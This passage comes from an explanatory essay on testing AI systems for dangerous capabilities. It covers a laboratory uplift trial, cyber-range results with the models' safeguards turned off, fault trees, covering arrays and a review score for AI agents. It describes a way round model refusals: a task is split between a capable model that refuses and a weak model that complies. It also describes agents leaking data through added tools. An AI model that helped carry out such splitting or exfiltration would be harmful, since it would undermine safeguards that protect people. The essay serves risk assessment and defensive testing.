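Small gains at each step should multiply. The success rate for cell culture was 1.24 times as high with AI. If the three core tasks were independent, the same gain on each would nearly double the chance of completing all three, from 6.6% to about 13%. A bottleneck may explain why this gain did not appear. On another core task, the models often gave incorrect information, and participants with AI chose the right materials about as often as those without it.

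The other explanation is chance, since only nine people completed the core sequence, four with AI and five without. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with an uncertainty range from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the uncertainty range still included no benefit.

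The core sequence was not a full end-to-end test either, because participants did the tasks separately, some in simplified form, and did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain the materials. A novice attempting a real project would have to complete more steps, each of which could fail.

The models used in the trial are now old. Participants had the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including o3 and the Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 series, with the companies' safety classifiers turned off. GPT-5 became available to them in August 2025, about two weeks before the trial ended, and even that model was 16 months old by December 2026. On the cyber ranges, models went from occasional success on a weakly defended network to consistent success on a hardened one in eight months, so the trial is poor evidence about what current models could do for a novice. Hong and colleagues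 warn against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate.

It remains good evidence against inferring laboratory ability directly from a question-and-answer test. The models available to participants included the one that outscored 94% of virologists, but both groups still rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

### The same model in different systems

The novices in the trial may not have used the models as well as they could have. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Experts can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, so the same model might help them much more. Among the novices, though, heavier users of AI were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture.

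A model's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and keep track of its work, and on how many tokens, or short pieces of words, it may process. In May, AISI limited single-skill tasks to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, but allowed up to 100 million on the ranges. When AISI removed the smaller limit, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at the one long task it had not always solved before. AISI expects that results on the ranges would also have improved with more than 100 million tokens.

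GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy cost $168, according to Zorz, so many attackers could afford several attempts. A model that finishes an attack in 30% of runs has a 66% chance of at least one success in three independent tries and a 97% chance in ten. Zorz also notes that better scaffolds or a person steering the model could raise the scores, and that AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

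Other parts of a system, such as safeguards, make it less dangerous. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for Zero Energy, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the same models. Disabling them makes sense for measuring ability, because safeguards can fail, but the danger from a released product depends on both the model's ability and its safeguards.

*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities by AI scientists from 11 countries, distinguishes an AI model, which is a program that turns inputs into outputs, from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components, such as content filters. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk" because the danger increasingly comes from the full system of model, tools, scaffold and autonomy. The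 company is a government contractor with a commercial interest in cyber defence, but AISI's results with larger budgets also support its argument.

A system can also contain several models, and researchers have found that people can misuse models together even if each one is safe alone. For example, a capable model may refuse harmful requests, while a weaker one accepts them but can't carry them out. A user can split up a task, giving the difficult but innocent-looking parts to the capable model and the openly harmful parts to the weak one. The task requires both ability and compliance, and neither model has both. A developer that tested only its own model would miss this danger.

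It is hard to say when a test result stops being valid, because the model may stay the same while someone adds a tool, a larger budget or a second model. For example, an AI agent can become able to leak data when its user connects one more tool. A threshold for the model alone therefore needs a margin for what users might add later.

### Averages over ten abilities

Researchers who measure general ability also have to choose between averaging scores and looking for bottlenecks. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can match a well-educated adult across the whole range of mental abilities. They scored models from 0 to 100% in ten domains, such as mathematics, reasoning and long-term memory, and took the average. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 58%.

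Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average allows compensation. GPT-5 got 58% even though its score for storing long-term memories was zero. Fourati replaces the ordinary average with a family of means that penalise gaps to different degrees:

mean = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p).

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores. When p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. Lower values of p penalise gaps more, and as p falls without limit, only the lowest score counts. Fourati's final measure averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1.

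| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's final measure | 7% | 24% |

If a task has ten independent steps and each score is the success rate on one step, raising the geometric mean of the scores to the tenth power gives the chance of completing the whole task, which the ordinary average does not determine.

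But the gap-penalising scores depend heavily on how the formula treats zeros. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a score of 16%. Replacing them with one ten-thousandth would raise the same model's score to 25%.

Fourati supports the new measure by comparing it with difficult reasoning tests. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on one of them, closer to the new measure's 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because a harder or easier test would have matched a different number.

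Fourati also simulates a model like GPT-5 with its memory storage score raised from 0 to 30%. The ordinary average would rise only from 58% to 61%, but the geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%. An overall score should rise sharply when a bottleneck is relieved, which is why a small improvement in one skill can matter more than large improvements in others.

A mean that penalises gaps suits a test of general intelligence, because a serious gap counts against generality, but it would be a poor measure of danger. A model with no long-term memory could still break into a network if the attack didn't require any. If the attack did require memory, a scaffold that saves notes to a file might supply enough. A gap lowers the risk of a particular danger only if the task requires the missing ability and no tool, person or other model can provide it.

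## Choosing which combinations to test

A test of a whole system covers only one combination of conditions, and each added yes/no condition doubles the number of combinations. Ten such conditions, such as whether an AI agent has internet access or long-term memory, form 1,024 combinations, and twenty form more than a million. At one test an hour, day and night, testing every combination would take about six weeks for ten conditions and 120 years for twenty.

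Testers therefore have to choose which combinations to test. They can reason backwards from a harm to the combinations that would cause it, work through every combination that involves only a few factors, or vary a few conditions in a controlled experiment.

### Working backwards from the harm

To build a fault tree, engineers start with a harm and ask what would directly cause it. They then ask the same about each cause until they reach conditions they can measure or estimate. An AND gate joins causes that must all be present, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough on their own. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of the method to a US study of nuclear reactor safety in 1975.

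Suppose a harm occurs when condition A is present with either B or both C and D. The tree has an AND gate at the top, which joins A to an OR gate. The OR gate joins B to a second AND gate, which joins C and D.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines a minimal cut set as the smallest combination of failures that causes the harm if all of them occur. "Smallest" means that removing any failure would leave a set that doesn't cause the harm. The example has two minimal cut sets, {A, B} and {A, C, D}. The set {A, B, C} also causes the harm, but it isn't minimal because A and B cause the harm without C.

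If adding a condition never makes things safer, the minimal cut sets describe the danger completely. They can also distinguish separate dangers, which a weighted sum often can't. The storeroom has two such sets: bleach with ammonia, and a wet floor with a frayed cable.

A fault tree can also give a probability. Suppose A holds 10% of the time, B 5%, and C and D 20% each, all independently:

chance of C and D = 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

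chance of B, or of C and D = 0.05 + 0.04 − 0.05 × 0.04 = 8.8%

chance of harm = 0.1 × 0.088 = 0.88%.

Preventing A would remove the harm entirely, while preventing B would only lower its chance to 0.4%.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence, because the same four separate probabilities are consistent with very different chances of harm. Suppose A and B share a cause, so that B holds 30% of the time when A does, but still only 5% of the time overall. The chance of harm is then 3.3%, almost four times as high as under independence. If A and B never occur together, the chance is 0.4%.

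### Risk models for AI

Fault trees suit machines whose parts fail in known ways. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that fault trees can fall short for AI, because engineers can't easily divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and an AI system may fail in ways that nobody included in the tree. In their framework, assessors examine a system's capabilities, its knowledge and what its surroundings allow it to do, then trace how these could lead to harms in society. They estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of giving exact probabilities.

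Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, put numbers on nine kinds of cyberattack. They object that capability thresholds treat each ability in isolation and never measure the risk itself. For each kind of attack, they estimate

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

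Because the factors multiply, moderate changes in each can have a large combined effect. If AI raised each of the four factors by 50%, the expected harm would be about five times as high (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1).

To estimate an attack's chance of success, Murray and colleagues divide it into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods, and treat every step they include as necessary. Experts estimate the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded, so the steps don't have to be independent. For example, three independent steps at 50% each give a 12.5% chance of success. If success at each step raises the chance of the next to 80%, the overall chance is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 32%.

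Some steps can succeed by any of several techniques, and the models do assume that these techniques work independently. If two techniques each work 40% of the time, the models give a 64% chance that at least one works. The true figure could be as low as 40% if both fail against the same defences. When conditions tend to occur together, assuming independence understates the risk at an AND gate, where all of them are needed, and overstates it at an OR gate, where any one is enough.

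The inputs to the nine models come from several places.

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Risk without AI | incident records and reports from governments, security firms and the media, with an expert check of each model |
| Abilities of the AI | scores on two hacking benchmarks |
| Effect of those abilities, one ransomware scenario | nine human experts |
| Effect of those abilities, the other eight scenarios | a language model playing five invented experts |

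In seven of the nine scenarios, the models gave a higher risk with the AI of late 2025 than without AI. The two exceptions may be partly due to the simulated experts, who often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates and so left out some of the extreme cases that raise an average. For the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimates implied much larger increases than the simulated experts' did, sometimes more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. AI has advanced a lot since late 2025, so their higher estimates, for AI that can solve every benchmark task in the models, are probably the better guide to current systems.

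Even these models run into the problem of too many combinations. Each of the ten factors in the ransomware model depends on one benchmark with five levels of difficulty, so every expert had to give 50 estimates. If each factor depended on two such benchmarks, every expert would have to give 250.

Heavy reliance on judgement has a precedent. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that the US nuclear regulator also uses expert estimates, and that many AI risks have no history to draw on. But nuclear engineers can check some estimates against records of component failures.

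Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 specialists, report that most current models assume their parameters are independent, which they call "rarely justified". For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. But a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be related, and estimating all of these relationships could add more uncertainty than it removes.

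An alternative is a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for each effect. It can represent any interaction between the causes of an effect, but an effect with ten yes/no causes needs a table with 1,024 rows.

The workshop also raised the problem that a model covering only some of the ways a harm could happen gives a lower bound on the risk, even if its probabilities are improved. It can help a company compare safeguards, but it can't show that a system is safe. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of such established risk and reliability methods for frontier AI as "comparatively limited".

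### Six tests for ten factors

A tester who doesn't know which combinations are dangerous can try every combination of a few factors, such as every pair. Ten yes/no factors form 45 pairs, and each pair has four settings: both present, only the first present, only the second present, or both absent. That makes 180 settings, but each test of the whole system covers 45 of them, one for each pair.

A covering array is a set of tests that includes every combination of settings for every group of factors of a chosen size. Six tests are enough to cover every pair among ten factors, A to J.

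| Test | Factors present |
|---|---|
| 1 | all ten |
| 2 | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | A, E, F, G |
| 4 | B, E, H, I |
| 5 | C, F, H, J |
| 6 | D, G, I, J |

Factors A and J are both present in test 1, only A is present in tests 2 and 3, only J in tests 5 and 6, and neither in test 4. Every other pair of factors also occurs in all four of these ways. Each factor appears in test 1 and in two of the other five tests, and no two factors share the same two, so each factor in a pair occurs at least once without the other. Two factors cover at most four of the last five tests, so at least one test contains neither.

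Choi, Kim and Oh (2011) describe this construction in *Structures and lower bounds for binary covering arrays* and restate a theorem that no other design can cover the pairs of more yes/no factors with the same number of tests. For m tests, the maximum number of factors is the number of ways to choose ⌊m/2⌋ − 1 items from m − 1, where ⌊m/2⌋ is half of m, rounded down.

| Tests | Most factors they can cover in pairs |
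|---|---|
| 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 |
| 7 | 15 |
| 8 | 35 |
| 10 | 126 |

Eight tests are therefore enough for the pairs among twenty factors, which have over a million combinations in all.

If adding a factor never makes things safer, test 1 alone shows whether any combination is dangerous. The tester can then find a minimal cut set with ten more tests by removing one factor at a time and putting it back only if the harm disappears. In the storeroom, the tester would remove first the bleach and then the ammonia, and leave both out because the wet floor and the frayed cable are still dangerous. Removing either of those two would end the danger, so both are necessary. To find the other dangerous pair, the tester would mend the cable and start again.

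The other five tests matter when a factor can protect against harm, as a filter or a monitor might. But the six tests are guaranteed to cover only pairs of factors. A and B occur together in tests 1 and 2, and C is present in both. If A and B were dangerous together but C were a safeguard that prevented the harm, all six tests could pass without showing what happens when C fails.

### How many factors real faults need

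Whether testing pairs is enough depends on how many factors a typical failure requires. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began studying this in 1999, using records of software faults. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) collects results from NIST and elsewhere. The table gives the share of failures that required at most a given number of factors.

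| Factors | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% | 17% |
| 2 | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% | 62% |
| 3 | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% | 87% |
| 4 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| 5 | 100% | 99% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

No failure needed more than six factors. Testing every pair would be certain to trigger 97% of the failures in medical devices but only 62% of those in network security. Testing every group of three would raise the network security figure to 87%. Choi and colleagues show that 12 tests can cover every group of three for up to eleven yes/no factors. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering groups of four to six factors for strong assurance, but notes that no such set of tests is guaranteed to find every defect.

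Only 109 of the 342 recalls in the medical device study had enough detail to count the factors, according to Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*. Failures with many causes are harder to describe, so they may be more common among the other 233. The browser and server figures could instead overstate the number of factors, because the researchers made cautious assumptions when a report didn't say whether a condition was necessary.

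The pattern may come partly from the way people write programs. Programs use conditions, such as "if the pressure is below 10", to decide what to do next. Among 7,685 such conditions in aircraft software, 74% involved one variable and 94% involved at most two. But most of the recorded failures involved more factors than these figures would lead us to expect, so simple conditions can't be the whole explanation.

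### Does the pattern carry over to AI?

An AI agent is partly ordinary software. Its permissions, filters and connections to other tools are settings that a tester can switch on and off. Faults in this part may well follow NIST's pattern, and the known attacks fit it so far. Data theft through an agent needs three conditions, which is within the table's range, but testing only pairs might miss it.

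The model itself differs from ordinary software because developers train it instead of writing out its conditions one by one. Testers also can't switch off a model's knowledge of chemistry the way they can remove its web access. More importantly, the number of abilities a harmful task requires depends on the task, not on how someone wrote a program. A cyberattack with 32 necessary steps requires success at all 32, even though ordinary software rarely fails for that many reasons at once.

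Kuhn and colleagues warn that their method may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on the order of events. This limit is serious for AI because an agent may take hundreds of actions in a row. They also call for separate studies of other classes of software. This limit is serious too, because none of the systems in their table was an AI model, so the figures can't show how many factors an AI tester needs to combine.

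An AI model's behavior also varies from one run to the next, so a single run can miss a dangerous combination. Testing six settings ten times each takes 60 runs.

Finally, someone has to decide what counts as a failure. A crash is obvious, but an expert may need hours to judge whether a model's laboratory instructions would work. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* describes the need to know the right result for each test as the method's most glaring problem. Generating more tests adds to the work of judging results.

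### A two-by-two experiment

A factorial experiment measures how much each factor contributes and whether the factors interact. In the simplest design, researchers vary two factors and test all four combinations. Suppose they ask novices and experts to attempt a difficult task and randomly give half of each group access to AI. The success rates in this example are invented.

| | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
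|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
| Experts | 30% | 60% | 30 points |

The interaction is the difference between the two differences:

(60 − 30) − (10 − 5) = 25 percentage points.

AI doubles the success rate in both groups, so researchers who compare ratios will find no interaction. The percentage-point increase in each group, together with the group's size, is more useful for estimating harm. AI would lead to 30 more successes among 100 experts and 50 more among 1,000 novices.

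A trial that tests only novices, like the 2025 laboratory study, provides data for only the top row. It can't show whether experts would gain 30 points or none.

Interactions are usually hard to estimate precisely. With 100 people in each of the four groups, the researchers could expect an uncertainty range of about 10 to 40 points around the interaction of 25. With 153 people in total, as in the laboratory study, the range would be about 1 to 49.

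Murray and colleagues would prefer controlled comparisons with and without AI to expert estimates, but point out that such studies are expensive and sometimes impossible. Nobody can run a realistic trial in which a state's best hackers attack another government. A trial also measures only the AI systems that exist at the time.

Researchers can save money by testing only some of the combinations, but they then risk confusing one cause with another. With three factors, four tests cover every setting of every pair: A alone, B alone, C alone, and all three together. Suppose the harm needs only A and B. It then appears only in the last test, where all three factors were present, so A, B and C look equally dangerous, although C is harmless. The researchers have found a danger but need at least one more test, with A and B but not C, to identify the combination responsible.

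### What each method costs and misses

Tests with AI agents are much cheaper than trials with people. A successful attack by GPT-6.2 Astra on the UK's hardened test network cost a median of $168. The table assumes ten runs per setting at that price.

| Method, for ten yes/no factors | Settings | Cost of runs | Dangers it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 6 | about $10,000 | those that depend on three or more factors |
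| Every group of three | 12 | about $20,000 | those that depend on four or more factors |
| Full experiment on four chosen factors | 16 | about $27,000 | those that depend on the other six |
| Full experiment on all ten | 1,024 | about $1.7 million | none among the ten, apart from those too rare to show up in ten runs |

A fault tree has no fixed place in this table because it mainly takes experts' time. A tree with five minimal cut sets would need only five settings to check, however many factors the cut sets contained. It is therefore the only way to find, with few tests, a danger that needs seven or eight conditions. But the experts have to know how the conditions combine as well as what they are, and the tests will miss any combination they don't know about. A covering array needs only the list of factors and can reveal a dangerous pair that no expert suspected.

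All of these methods fail if the dangerous factor isn't on the list. On the UK's test network, a mistake in the router's settings let the AI models skip a stage the designers had meant to include. A tree based on the intended design would have treated that stage as necessary, and a covering array would have had no factor for the mistake. The end-to-end test revealed the mistake because the models were free to choose their own route through the network.

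### A score with overrides and end-to-end tests

A company that reviews many AI agents could use each method where it works best. Suppose it records ten yes/no conditions for every agent:

- untrusted input
- access to private data
- external communication
- the power to change state
- no backups
- long-term memory
- contact with other agents
- unattended operation
- a large computing budget
- poor activity logs.

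Each condition is worth one point. The total determines the order in which staff review the agents, and a total of 6 or more leads to a full review. Rough weights are good enough for this purpose, since a mistake usually means only that an agent waits a little longer.

The company then uses fault trees to identify combinations that need safeguards regardless of the total score, just as one extreme vital sign triggers an urgent review in NEWS2. It might start with three: untrusted input with the power to change state; untrusted input with private data and external communication; and the power to change state with no backups. A short list of overrides can represent all three, which no single weighted sum can do.

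End-to-end tests cost the most, so the company reserves them for agents close to a limit. An agent qualifies if its total is 5, one point below the cut-off. It also qualifies if the only thing keeping it from having a named combination is a safeguard that might fail or an answer that staff aren't sure about.

| Agent | Conditions present | Total | Named combination | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
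| 1 | untrusted input, changing state | 2 | yes | adds safeguards before use |
| 2 | private data, memory | 2 | no | reviews it in turn |
| 3 | untrusted input, private data, memory; a filter blocks communication | 3 | only the filter prevents it | tests whether an attacker can get data out |
| 4 | private data, communication, memory, other agents, unattended operation | 5 | no | tests the whole system |

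The score alone would rank agent 4 first and treat agents 1 and 2 as equals. The overrides flag agent 1, and the test of agent 3 shows whether the filter works. When the company introduces a new type of agent, it could also run the six pairwise tests in an isolated environment. It would then add an override for any dangerous combination it found.

A developer of frontier models could follow the same plan. It would use cheap component tests to rank new models, apply joint thresholds as overrides, and run end-to-end tests on any model close to a threshold.

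The company can still miss an agent with a low total and a dangerous combination that nobody has named. To estimate how common such agents are, it can run end-to-end tests on a random sample of the agents it would otherwise pass. If 5% of those agents were dangerous and the tests always detected the danger, a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of revealing at least one. Finding none would therefore be good evidence that the share is below 5%, but weak evidence against a dangerous combination that occurs in one agent in 10,000.
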